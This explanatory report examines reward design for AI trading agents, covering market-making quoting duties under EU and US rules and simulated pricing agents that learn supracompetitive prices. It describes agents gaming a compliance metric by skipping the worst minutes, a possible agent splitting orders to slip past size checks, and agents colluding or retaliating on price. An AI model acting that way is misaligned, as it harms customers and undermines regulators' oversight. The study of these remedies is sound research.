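Some public goals are already legal duties. A market maker may have to keep quoting for a set share of the day, and any investment firm that trades by algorithm in the EU must block certain orders before they reach the market. A designer can put such a duty into the reward as a penalty, impose it as a hard limit, or rely on someone paying the firm for the service. The choice affects whether the agent quotes in the worst minutes of the day, and who bears the cost if it does.

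### What the rules require

The main EU rules on market making are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578*, which has applied since January 2018. A firm that quotes on both sides of the market for at least half the hours of continuous trading, on half the trading days in a month, must sign an agreement with the trading venue to quote for at least 50% of those hours every day. An agent that never quotes for more than 49% of those hours has no such duty.

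A quote counts only if the bid and the offer are in the book at the same time, their sizes differ by no more than 50%, and the gap between them is within the venue's maximum.

The duty lapses only in the exceptional circumstances listed in the Regulation, and scheduled news is not one of them. The list includes war, strikes, cyber sabotage, disorderly trading, and volatility that triggers safeguards such as trading halts in most of the instruments on that part of the market. Problems at the firm itself, such as a failed data feed or trouble with capital or margin, also count if they prevent prudent risk management.

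The venue announces most of these events, so a program can read them from a feed. The venue does not announce the firm's own problems, and an agent could cause some of them by building up so much inventory that its margin runs short. A designer should therefore be wary of allowing every such absence without penalty.

This list has applied since January 2018 with no known changes, according to Better Regulation's legal database entry *Article 3 Exceptional circumstances*. The UK has an almost identical list in the FCA's *Article 3 Exceptional circumstances*.

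Exchanges can require more than the minimum. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 London Stock Exchange document that requires market makers in exchange-traded products to quote for at least 90% of continuous trading. They also cite a 2019 Deutsche Börse rule that sets the requirement at 50% of daily trading hours, averaged over each month.

US rules put more emphasis on price. After the Flash Crash, the SEC approved rules that banned stub quotes, starting in December 2010. In the largest shares, a market maker's quotes had to be within 8% of the best price for most of the day. The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 104 sets a stricter standard for designated market makers, the firms the exchange assigns to particular shares. They must have an order at the best bid or offer for at least 15% of the day in thinly traded shares and 10% in busier ones.

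A separate EU regulation, 2017/589, covers all algorithmic trading by investment firms. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how supervisors should apply it. Firms must test their algorithms, assess them every year and check every order before sending it. The checks include limits on price, order size and the number of messages, and also apply to market makers' quotes.

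### A 90% duty in three forms

Suppose a market-making agent must quote for 90% of a 500-minute day, so it may be absent for 50 minutes. The day has 400 calm minutes, in which quoting earns an average of $10 a minute. In 80 rough minutes, quoting loses $30 a minute because prices move before the agent can adjust its quotes. In 20 crash minutes, it loses $200 a minute. The agent can tell which kind of minute it is in.

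The simplest way to include the duty in the reward is a penalty:

reward = trading profit − w × minutes absent

The agent then quotes in any minute where the expected loss is less than w. This table shows the results, with trading profit before penalties:

| Objective | Calm minutes quoted | Rough | Crash | Share of day | Trading profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 400 | 0 | 0 | 80% | $4,000 |
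| Penalty of $20 a minute | 400 | 0 | 0 | 80% | $4,000 |
| Penalty of $50 a minute | 400 | 80 | 0 | 96% | $1,600 |
| Penalty of $250 a minute | 400 | 80 | 20 | 100% | −$2,400 |
| At least 90% of the day | 400 | 50 | 0 | 90% | $2,500 |

No fixed penalty reliably makes the agent quote for 90% of the day. With a penalty just below $30 it quotes for 80% of the day, and with one just above $30 it quotes for 96%. A fine for each day of non-compliance doesn't work if it is smaller than the cost of complying. Meeting the duty costs the firm $1,500 a day, so paying a $1,000 fine is cheaper.

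The duty can also be a running constraint, which deducts a multiplier λ from the agent's reward for each minute of absence. The algorithm raises λ after a day with more than 10% absence and lowers it after a day with less. If every day were like this one and the adjustments were small, λ would stay near $30. The agent would quote for 96% of the day on five days in eight and for 80% on the other three. It would average 90%, but it would break a daily 90% rule on three days in eight.

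The averaging period therefore has to match the one in the legal duty. A monthly average of 50% alone would let an agent be absent for 10 of 21 trading days. The EU Regulation prevents this by measuring presence separately for each day.

A hard limit enforces the duty every day. A program outside the learned policy counts the minutes when the agent isn't quoting and, after 50, removes "do not quote" from its options. Whatever the agent has learned, it can't quote for less than 90% of the day unless the system fails. However, the agent needs the count as an input to plan how to use its remaining minutes of absence.

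### Saving absences for the worst minutes

The agent that meets the 90% duty in the table is absent for all 20 crash minutes and takes its other 30 minutes of absence during rough trading. This is the most profitable way to comply.

It is also when other traders most need the quotes. Suppose 10 people want to trade in each calm minute, 20 in each rough minute and 100 in each crash minute, for a total of 7,600 over the day. The agent quotes for 90% of the minutes, but only 5,000 of those people, about 66%, want to trade during those minutes.

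Under the EU minimum of 50%, the duty would have no effect on this agent, and the multiplier would stay at zero. The agent already quotes for 80% of the day when it maximises profit alone, so it could skip every rough and crash minute and still be absent for another 150 minutes without breaching the duty.

An agent that plans further ahead gains more from its permitted absences. Suppose the rough minutes come in the morning and the crash in the afternoon. An agent that looks only a few minutes ahead uses up its 50 minutes in the morning. The block then forces it to quote throughout the crash, and it ends the day with a loss of $900. An agent that looks further ahead saves 20 minutes for the crash and makes $2,500. If a saved minute is useful only in a crash, saving it is worthwhile when the chance of needing it exceeds 15%, because the agent gives up $30 now for a chance to avoid losing $200.

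With several market makers, the timing of absences matters even more. If three firms were each absent for 10% of the day at independent random times, all three would be away together for about half a minute. If they all left in response to the same signal, they could be away together for 50 minutes and still have met their duty. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned of a similar risk on a larger scale, that agents could amplify volatility by all reacting in the same way at once, as reported in The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026).

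One remedy is to count people instead of minutes. If the agent had to quote for 90% of the people who want to trade, it would quote in every calm and rough minute and in 12.4 of the 20 crash minutes, but it would lose $880 that day. A firm that expected many such days would give up market making or cut its quoting to just below the level at which the duty applies. Profits on calmer days might cover the loss, but only if crashes are rare enough.

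### What a block can enforce

Blocks work best for prohibitions. ESMA distinguishes a soft block, which warns traders but lets them proceed, from a hard block, which they cannot override. Firms must have hard blocks, which ESMA wants written into the algorithm's code where possible. Any change to their settings should involve the risk and compliance departments.

ESMA also anticipates that traders could get round a limit on order size by splitting a large order into small ones that each pass the check. It therefore expects firms to apply the limit to the original order and the running total as well as to each part. A learned agent might start splitting orders without anyone intending it, because only the small ones go through.

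A duty to quote is harder to turn into a hard limit than a ban on bad orders, which needs only a rule that recognises them. When the agent runs out of permitted absences, something has to choose the price and size of a quote that the agent would otherwise not make. If the agent chooses, it will pick the widest spread and smallest size that still count. The ban on stub quotes ended bids of a penny, but a market maker in a $100 share could still bid $92 within the 8% band. That bid would be of little use to someone who wanted to sell at the current price.

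Two hard limits can also conflict. Suppose a firm's price check rejects any quote more than 5% from the last reliable price, and the share price falls by 7%. The check then blocks the quotes that the market-making agreement requires. Unless one of the exceptional circumstances applies, the agent cannot satisfy both rules. ESMA asks firms to take volatility into account when setting limits, which makes such conflicts less likely, but the designer still has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

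Unlike a hard limit, a penalty lets the agent weigh a minor breach against a large loss, and it rewards improvement above the legal minimum. But the agent will break the duty whenever the profit outweighs the penalty. A penalty is also harder for a compliance officer to check. The officer can read a hard limit's code and see what it forbids, but can't tell much from a penalty weight of $50 until the agent has been through a crash.

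### Paying for quotes

A third approach is to make quoting profitable when the firm would otherwise leave. A payment of $50 for each minute quoted leads to the same best policy as a penalty of $50 for each minute missed, because the two rewards differ by $25,000 over the 500-minute day whatever the agent does. But the firm is $25,000 a day better off with the payment, which can keep it in business.

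The cost of the payment depends on when it applies. Keeping the agent in the market during the crash takes slightly more than $200 a minute, and paying that rate all day would cost over $100,000. If the venue paid only in the rough and crash minutes, and just enough to cover the agent's losses, it would spend about $6,400, or 84 cents for each person who wanted to trade that day.

European Commission rules already require some trading venues to have a scheme that rewards market makers for quoting in stressed conditions. The requirement covers liquid shares and some related products traded on a continuous order book. The duty to quote continues in stressed conditions because they are less severe than the exceptional circumstances that suspend it. Each venue defines stressed conditions by sudden changes in price and volume, and must tell the firms in the scheme when they apply. The period after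 a trading halt always counts as stressed. Payments for quoting in ordinary conditions are optional, and a venue may limit them to the best performers.

Overly generous payments for stress can create a bad incentive. If the venue paid $250 for a crash minute that cost the firm $200, the agent would earn $50 a minute in a crash and only $10 in calm trading. It would then have a reason to make crashes last longer, much like the model that profits from market stress in the Bank of England's hypothetical scenario. A payment that covers only the loss avoids this, but the venue has to estimate the loss, and the firm has a reason to exaggerate it.

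The scheme also needs funding. The venue can accept lower profit or charge its customers more, but higher fees may drive some of them away. In Aldridge's model of herding, a small rebate delayed the market makers' exit but did not prevent it.

### A contract between an exchange and a market maker

Baldacci, Manziuk and colleagues (2019), in *Market making and incentives design in the presence of a dark pool*, used reinforcement learning to design payments of this kind. In their model, one market maker trades on an exchange's public order book and in its dark pool, where orders are hidden and normally trade at the midpoint between the public bid and ask prices. The public spread is fixed, so the market maker chooses only how many shares to offer and bid for in each place. The exchange earns a fee on every share traded, so it wants more trading.

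The contract has four parts:

- a fixed sum, just large enough for the market maker to accept the contract
- a payment for each trade, which depends on the venue and on whether the market maker bought or sold
- compensation for part of the change in the value of its inventory
- a continuous adjustment that pays for the remaining price risk and deducts what the market maker can expect to gain from trading and from the payments

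With the risk aversion Baldacci and colleagues chose for each side, the exchange takes on a third of the price risk. If the market maker holds 300 shares and the price drops by 10 cents, it loses $30 and the exchange pays it $10. If the price rises, the exchange takes a third of the gain. After allowing for risk, the contract as a whole gives the market maker only the minimum it would accept, and the exchange keeps any further benefit.

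Baldacci and colleagues made the payments depend on trades because market makers cancel many of their quotes before anyone can use them. Compliance with legal duties is usually measured by displayed quotes. On the invented day, a payment of slightly more than $2 a trade would keep the agent quoting throughout, if everyone who wanted to trade did so. The total paid would rise automatically when more people needed the service, without the venue having to declare a period of stress. But it would cost about $15,200, more than twice the cost of the targeted payments, because most of the money would go to trades that were already profitable.

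To find the contract, the researchers first trained a neural network to choose the market maker's best volumes for any set of payments. They then trained two more networks to find the best payments for the exchange, given how the market maker would respond.

Without a contract, a market maker with little inventory split its orders evenly between the public book and the dark pool. One with a lot of stock to sell placed a large sell order in the public book to encourage buyers to use the dark pool, where it sold to them. With the contract, the market maker with little inventory moved some of its volume from the dark pool to the public book, and the one with a lot to sell kept its public orders balanced. Baldacci and colleagues describe this second change as preventing an artificial manipulation of the market.

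The contract had much less influence when volatility was four times as high, and the market maker went back to the strategy it used without a contract. Baldacci and colleagues explain that volatility brings more trading in their model, so the market maker is more willing to post large orders on the side where it wants to trade. The formula for arriving orders supports this, because moving from a balanced public book to a completely one-sided one cuts trades on the crowded side by 53% at the lower volatility but only 17% at the higher. The market maker therefore loses less by ignoring the exchange's wishes when volatility is high.

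This is a reason for caution about payments that work in calm markets, but it is not direct evidence about crashes. The model has no informed traders and no option to abandon the contract, and its exchange maximises fee income rather than the public interest. More orders in the public book increased the exchange's income and also benefited other traders. In this model, an exchange would have no reason to pay for a service that did not affect its income.

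### An exchange that is rewarded for fairness

Dwarakanath and colleagues gave the exchange a public-interest term of its own. In their 2022 study, a simulated exchange learned which fees to charge while a market maker learned how to quote. The exchange's reward was

reward = fees − payments + w × fairness

The weight w ranged from 0 to 10,000. Every minute, the exchange chose one of six pairs of charges, in cents per share:

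| Fee for traders who accept a quote | Payment to the trader who posted it | Exchange's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

In the last three rows, the exchange pays the customer and charges the market maker, as real exchanges known as inverted exchanges do. The market maker kept its trading profit and its payments from the exchange. It chose the depth of its quotes and a half-spread of 0.5 to 2.5 cents.

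As the weight on fairness rose, the exchange charged customers more and paid the market maker more. With some settings, it changed from an inverted exchange to an ordinary one. The exchange's profit fell and small traders' profits rose.

Small traders did better even though they paid higher fees. Going from a rebate of 0.25 cents to a fee of 0.30 cents costs them 0.55 cents a share. They can still come out ahead if the exchange's payments lead the market maker to narrow its half-spread by more than that, or to quote more shares so that trades move the price less. Dwarakanath and colleagues attribute the improvement to this kind of response. In their 2021 experiment, the market maker tended to earn less when it made small traders' results more equal. In this one, the exchange gave up profit to compensate the market maker.

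The fairness term is not quite a measure of equality, however. Its starting point is an inequality index that is best when everyone earns the same. The researchers split the index into groups and gave weight only to the market maker and small traders, leaving out everyone else. When all the weight is on small traders, the formula for unfairness simplifies to

(1/2n) × Σ [(yᵢ/μ)² − 1]

where yᵢ is a small trader's profit, the sum covers only small traders, n is the number of traders of all kinds and μ is their average profit. For a given μ, this is lowest when every small trader breaks even. If they all gain $2, the score is as bad as if they all lose $2.

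In the simulation, small traders bought and sold at random, so they probably lost money on average. A reward term that moved their profits towards zero would then have raised those profits, which fits the result. In a market where small traders were making money, the same term could make them worse off.

Dividing by μ causes another problem. One trader's gain is largely another's loss, so the average, μ, can be close to zero. Halving μ quadruples (yᵢ/μ)² even if no small trader's profit has changed. Part of the exchange's fairness reward may therefore have come from changes in μ.

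Dwarakanath and colleagues also tested putting more of the weight on the market maker. At high values of w, this raised profits for the market maker, small traders and the exchange. They conclude that rewarding the market maker encourages it to serve small traders well. But with all the weight on the market maker, the term is best when the market maker's profit is zero, so the formula explains the rise in that profit only if the market maker started with a loss.

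The study reports rescaled profits, so it does not show how many dollars of profit the exchange gave up for a given gain to small traders. It also does not explain why a commercial exchange would adopt such a reward. A regulator could require one, or competition for customers might make fairness profitable. Without either, the exchange has the same reason as a market maker to leave out the fairness term.

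### Choosing between the three

Different parts of a market maker's duty call for different methods. A block suits a ban on absurd prices or oversized orders, because these are easy to recognise and no profit justifies a breach. A daily limit suits a minimum quoting share, provided that stressed minutes are counted separately or given more weight. If quoting through a crash costs more than a firm can earn on ordinary days, a limit will make the firm leave, and the venue will have to pay for the service or do without it. A penalty is most useful for encouraging an agent to do better than the minimum.

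No published experiment appears to have compared all three approaches on the same market. The examples above assume that the agent recognises a crash at once and that its quotes do not affect how long the crash lasts. If quotes shorten a crash, staying in the market costs less than the table suggests, and an agreement that keeps all the market makers quoting could even pay for itself.

### What regulators say about trading agents' objectives

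Current rules govern how firms test and control a trading agent more than what it maximises. ESMA defines an algorithmic trading strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues "a defined trading objective", and gives market making as an example. The definition does not require the objective to include anything besides the firm's own aims. The EU's main trading law and Regulation 2017/589 do not mention AI specifically. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although its list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

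ESMA's guidance affects how a firm can build a duty into an agent. Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA lists retraining as an example. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. A multiplier that keeps updating while the agent trades carries this risk because it changes the agent's behaviour a little at a time. A firm could test the updating rule itself and cap the multiplier, so that the agent stays within a range it has already tested. A fixed block needs no updating, but the firm would still have to retest an agent retrained around it.

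Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. ESMA's guidance is formally optional, but in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) described the Bank of England's work with other countries' authorities on simulating trading agents that herd. She said the work could also explore how agents' "objective functions should best take account of public policy objectives", but she did not propose a rule.

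Breeden returned to autonomous agents in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026). According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she doubted that firms could rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. For example, a market maker that revises its quotes every second makes 30,000 decisions in a 500-minute day, so a person can approve its limits but not each quote.

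The Bank of England is also researching "kill switches" for AI, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A kill switch, the bluntest form of block, would stop an agent selling into a crash, but it would also remove the quotes of a market maker helping to slow one. A switch that cancelled only orders that increased an agent's position would let the agent keep offering to sell what it held or buy back what it owed, but the agent would then quote on only one side of the market.

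## Can reward design stop pricing agents from settling on high prices?

Most sellers have no duty to quote, and competition protects their customers. If one seller charges too much, another can win its customers by charging less. This protection fails if learned agents find that price cuts leave all of them worse off. In simulations, agents rewarded only for their own profit often settle on supracompetitive prices, which are higher than competing sellers would reach in a single round. They do so without being told to cooperate and without communicating except through their prices. Whether a different reward can prevent this depends partly on why it happens.

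### A pricing game for two sellers

Most of the experiments use the same game. In each period, two sellers choose their prices at the same time, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. If prices are in dollars and there are 100 potential customers, the first seller's sales are

100 × E₁ / (E₁ + E₂ + 1), where E = exp((2 − price) / 0.25)

Each unit costs the seller $1. These are the results for some pairs of prices:

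| Prices | Sales | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both $1.473 | 47.1 each | $22.29 each |
| Both $1.70 | 43.5 each | $30.42 each |
| Both $1.925 | 36.5 each | $33.75 each |
| $1.66 and $1.925 | 62.4 and 21.6 | $41.17 and $19.99 |

At the competitive price of $1.473, neither seller can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.925.

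At the monopoly price of $1.925, either seller could gain $7.42 for one period by cutting its price to $1.66. Suppose the rival responds by charging the competitive price, and both sellers stay there for one period before returning to $1.925. The price-cutter loses $11.46 in that period, or $10.89 when discounted to the time of the cut at a factor of 0.95. Even a one-period punishment can therefore make a price cut unprofitable.

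Researchers usually report the profit gain, which is the distance from competitive to monopoly profit that the sellers have covered:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Some studies apply the profit gain formula to prices instead, which gives lower numbers. For example, when both sellers charge $1.70, the price is 50% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but the profit gain is 71%.

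### Two agents that learned to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two agents play this game using Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each possible price in each state. The state here was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 states, so each agent's table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the agent updated the entry it had just used:

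new estimate = old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new state − old estimate)

The agent normally charged the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tried a random price. These random trials became rarer until they stopped.

The agents reached a profit gain of about 85%. Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to cut its price for one period. The other agent cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts. High prices also emerged when the agents had different costs or faced different demand, and when there were more than two.

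### Threats or incomplete learning?

If threats of punishment keep prices high, a reward that discourages retaliation should bring them down. But prices may instead be high because the agents stopped experimenting before they learned how to profit from undercutting. In that case, the agents need more experience with price cuts.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether high prices depend on the threat of retaliation. Hansen and colleagues got high prices from simple algorithms that had no means of punishing rivals. Asker and colleagues studied agents that ignored the future, and found that prices fell to the competitive level if the agents also learned what every other price would have earned. Calvano and colleagues responded in a later paper that the high prices in their experiment depended on the discount factor. One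 would expect this if the threat of retaliation kept prices high, since an agent that cares little about the future has little to fear from it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, turned off the learning and examined their strategies. The average price was 67% of the way to the monopoly price, or about $1.78. If both sellers charged exactly that, their profit gain would be 87%, close to the original result.

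The apparent punishment also reappeared. After one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own in 99% of pairs, and 98% of pairs later returned to their earlier prices. But in 94% of pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price rise. Punishing an agent for charging more seems pointless, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a threat can in principle cover any departure from an established price.

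The return to high prices is also weak evidence of threats. Once learning stops, each pair of prices leads to the same next pair every time, so the researchers could trace the path from all 225 possible starting pairs. For 914 pairs of agents, every starting pair led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so those agents would return to high prices after any disturbance.

The agents also responded badly to a real threat of punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had them compete against a program that charged a high price until a rival undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it.

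Finally, the researchers calculated whether price cuts would be profitable. A one-period cut lowered the agent's discounted profit in 92% of pairs. But an agent that knew its rival's strategy and planned a series of prices could have earned 17.5% more, on average, than it did with its own strategy. In all but one pair, at least one agent could have gained this way.

These results suggest that incomplete learning is a large part of the explanation. Retaliation still matters, because an agent that tries a single price cut usually loses money. The gain from the best plan was also smaller, at 10.4%, in five pairs that trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment.

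Replacing one seller's agent with a separately trained one might lower prices for a while without changing the reward. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents that had trained separately, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop, but prices partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods as their agents kept learning. Replacement would not work with every design, because Eschenbaum and colleagues found that agents that remember only their own last price can keep prices high with new partners.

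### How quickly agents learn to charge more

The original agents needed about a million periods of training, which would take more than a century if prices changed every hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) cut this to about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years, with an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks instead of a table so that the agent also learns about similar prices from each result.

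Across 100 runs, the profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. Frick tested each trained agent by forcing it to cut its price for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests, and in the rest it typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. The 36% probably overstates how often undercutting was truly unprofitable, since a planned series of cuts can be profitable when a single cut is not. When Frick repeated the cut for five periods, it was still unprofitable in 83% of the cases where a single cut had been unprofitable.

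Another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reached a profit gain of more than 80% in around 5,000 periods, equivalent to seven months. It learned to charge high prices whatever its rival did, so a reward that only discouraged retaliation would have no effect on it.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The increase took around two years. It is unclear whether the software learned by trial and error, as the simulated agents did.

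### Penalising retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a reward that penalises agents for responding to price cuts. Their method, CURB, has five steps:

1. Record the prices that both sellers charged in the last 500 periods.
2. Classify a rival's price as a cut if it is below the median of its recent prices.
3. Compare the prices the agent charged just after a cut with those it charged at other times.
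4. Deduct a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the difference.
5. Every 100 periods, add five invented experiences in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate.

The measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |share of the time at each price after a cut − share at other times|

Suppose an agent charges $1.47 80% of the time after a cut and 10% of the time otherwise, and charges $1.77 in all other periods. The two shares each differ by 0.7, so TV is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7), or 0.7. The reward is

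reward = profit / monopoly profit − λ × TV

With λ at 0.2, the agent loses 14% of the monopoly profit in every period. There is no penalty if the agent ignores its rival's price cuts, or if its average price after a cut is at least as high as at other times.

In the two-seller price game, Q-learners without CURB had an average profit gain of 88%. With CURB's weight λ set to 0.2, the average fell to 0.3%, and both sellers charged almost exactly the competitive price. A weight of 0.05 had little effect, and 0.1 was partly effective. With three sellers, a weight of 0.2 was only partly effective, but 0.5 brought the profit gain close to zero. CURB also substantially reduced the profit gain of agents that used neural networks.

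Sivachandran and Paleja also tested a market in which two sellers each choose how much to produce, and the price is 200 minus their total output. With no production costs, competing sellers each produce 66.7 units and the price is 66.7. If they cooperate, each produces 50 units and the price is 100. A weight of 0.5 reduced the profit gain to zero, while hiding the sellers' exact quantities from each other reduced it only partly.

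In the price game, the penalty alone only partly lowered the profit gain, and the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. Agents seem to need both a reason not to retaliate and evidence that undercutting is profitable. This fits the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which found that retaliation deterred simple price cuts and that agents had missed more profitable cuts.

### What CURB guarantees

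Sivachandran and Paleja offer a proof that if the weight is high enough, two sellers cannot settle into an arrangement that relies on punishment. If the program classifies price cuts perfectly, the weight must exceed

(range of profit)² / average loss per period from being punished

with everything measured in units of monopoly profit. In the price game, one period's profit ranges from about 0.27 to 1.27, so the numerator is about 1. If the punishment is to charge the competitive price forever, the loss is 0.34 per period and the weight must be almost 3. The threshold cannot be below about 1 for any punishment, yet the experiments used weights of 0.5 or less. Their success is therefore not an example of the guarantee at work.

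The proof also relies on the weak assumption that a Q-learner will find the strategy with the highest reward after penalties. The penalty depends on the last 500 periods, so the agent's next price barely changes it, and it has little effect on which price looks best to the agent.

The penalty may work in practice because the agent updates only the estimate it has just used. As the penalty lowers that estimate, prices the agent has not tried recently look better by comparison. CURB may therefore work partly by making agents experiment again.

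Even a valid guarantee against punishment would not rule out high prices. Two agents that always charged $1.925 would receive no penalty, because neither would be responding to the other. Sivachandran and Paleja added the invented experiences to address this, but they have no proof that this works. The program also has to calculate the profit from each invented price cut, which requires knowledge of customer demand that a real seller may not have.

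CURB could also discourage ordinary competition. If a rival lowers its price because its costs have fallen, a competing agent would normally lower its own price too. CURB penalizes this cut as if it were retaliation, so customers might not get that second price cut.

### How the wording of a goal changes prices

Agents built on language models can reach high prices much faster, because they do not have to learn the market from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents played the price game for 300 periods. Each saw up to 100 periods of past prices and could leave notes for itself. The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two sets of instructions.

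Both versions told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different pricing strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

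The agents' notes help explain the difference. Agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers restarted completed runs from earlier points after replacing an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged significantly more.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies:

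- a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market
- a deduction from profit for expected legal damages, which grew with the size and duration of overcharging
- a third seller that charged random prices around $1.47

The damages formula was

reported profit = profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharges

Garra did not tell the agents about the formula, so they saw only the reduced profit. These were the average prices over the last 50 periods, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and instructions:

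| Remedy | "Do not undermine profitability" | "Undercutting increases sales" | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

Damages worked better than a warning and brought the higher prices close to the competitive level. They had little effect when prices were already low, because there was little overcharging to penalise. The third seller lowered prices most, but part of this effect came from the ordinary competition an extra seller brings.

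Changing the wording affected prices more than either the warning or the damages did. With the second version of the instructions, the agents charged less than the competitive price even though their stated goal was to maximise profit. The price gap between the two versions was no longer statistically significant under any of the remedies, but with only seven runs each, a real gap could easily have gone undetected.

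### Market makers rewarded for a rival's losses

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, changed the reward in a more direct way. They trained a market maker, A, to maximise profit with an inventory penalty, and then trained three competitors against it. The first had the same kind of reward as A. The reward for the second, a spoiler, was minus A's reward, so it gained whenever A lost. The third had a mixed reward:

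reward = ω × own reward − (1 − ω) × A's reward − penalty × (ω − 0.5)²

At every step, the agent chose ω, the weight on its own profit, and the penalty discouraged it from moving far from an equal mix. It settled on an ω of about 0.70.

| Competitor | Average spread | A's profit | Competitor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96 | 506 | – |
| Profit-seeker | 4.62 | 193 | 275 |
| Mixed reward | 4.63 | 172 | 285 |
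| Spoiler | 4.01 | 81 | 261 |

A earned about 10% less against a competitor with the mixed reward than against an ordinary profit-seeking one, but the average spread was almost the same. Adding any competitor narrowed the spread compared with A alone, so most of the benefit came from having a competitor rather than from the mixed reward.

The spoiler helped customers much more. It quoted a half-spread of 1.48 and handled 84% of trades. The average half-spread, weighted by each agent's share of trades, was about 1.65, compared with 2.26 when A faced a profit-seeker and 2.24 when it faced the mixed agent. However, a firm that lost most of its business to a spoiler might leave the market. Customers would then depend on the spoiler alone, and with no rival left to harm, it would have no incentive to keep spreads narrow.

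Wang and colleagues found no evidence of collusion. They suggest this is because the agents could not influence the midpoint price in their market. The experiment was also a weak test of collusion, because the agents could not see each other's quotes and agent A did not keep learning while its competitors trained. The agents therefore had little opportunity to develop the kind of mutual adjustment seen in the price game.

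### Why would a firm adopt a less profitable reward?

Sellers have a strong reason to avoid a reward like CURB's. In the price game, two sellers that cut their price from $1.78 to the competitive level would each lose about 31% of their profit. Changing the wording of a language model's goal can reduce profit just as much. If both sellers charged the average prices in Garra's experiment without remedies, each would earn about 39% less with the second version of the instructions than with the first. A firm that tested both would probably keep the first, and it could truthfully say it had never told its agent to collude.

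Firms may even prefer agents that learn slowly. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each seller chooses between a high and a low price, and both always end up choosing the low one. In their example, each seller earns 8 if both prices are high and loses 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 9 and the other loses 3. A seller is therefore better off with the low price, by 1 if the rival's price is high and by 2 if it is low.

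As one agent charges the low price more often, the other has a stronger reason to follow. A firm whose agent learns quickly therefore speeds up its rival's price cuts too. When the rival's learning rate is 1 and both agents start by charging the high price 90% of the time, the firm earns the most with a slightly lower learning rate of about 0.91. A regulator that checked only final prices would find nothing wrong, although customers had paid high prices for longer.

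Self-interest sometimes favours lower prices. The audit of Q-learners shows that a firm with a better plan could profit by undercutting its rival. Wang and colleagues also tested their spoiler, which is rewarded for harming a rival, with the profit-seeking agent as its target. The spoiler earned 234, slightly more than the 219 and 223 that two copies of the profit-seeker earned against each other. This advantage might disappear if the rival could adapt or adopted the same reward.

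Without such an advantage, a firm needs outside pressure to add a penalty for high prices to its agent's reward. Expected damages like those in Garra's experiment would give it a financial reason to do so, but only if the law made it liable.

### What competition law covers

Current competition law mainly addresses agreements between firms. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it helped them coordinate rent increases. Since then, some states have passed laws on pricing algorithms, including a New York law that covers residential rents.

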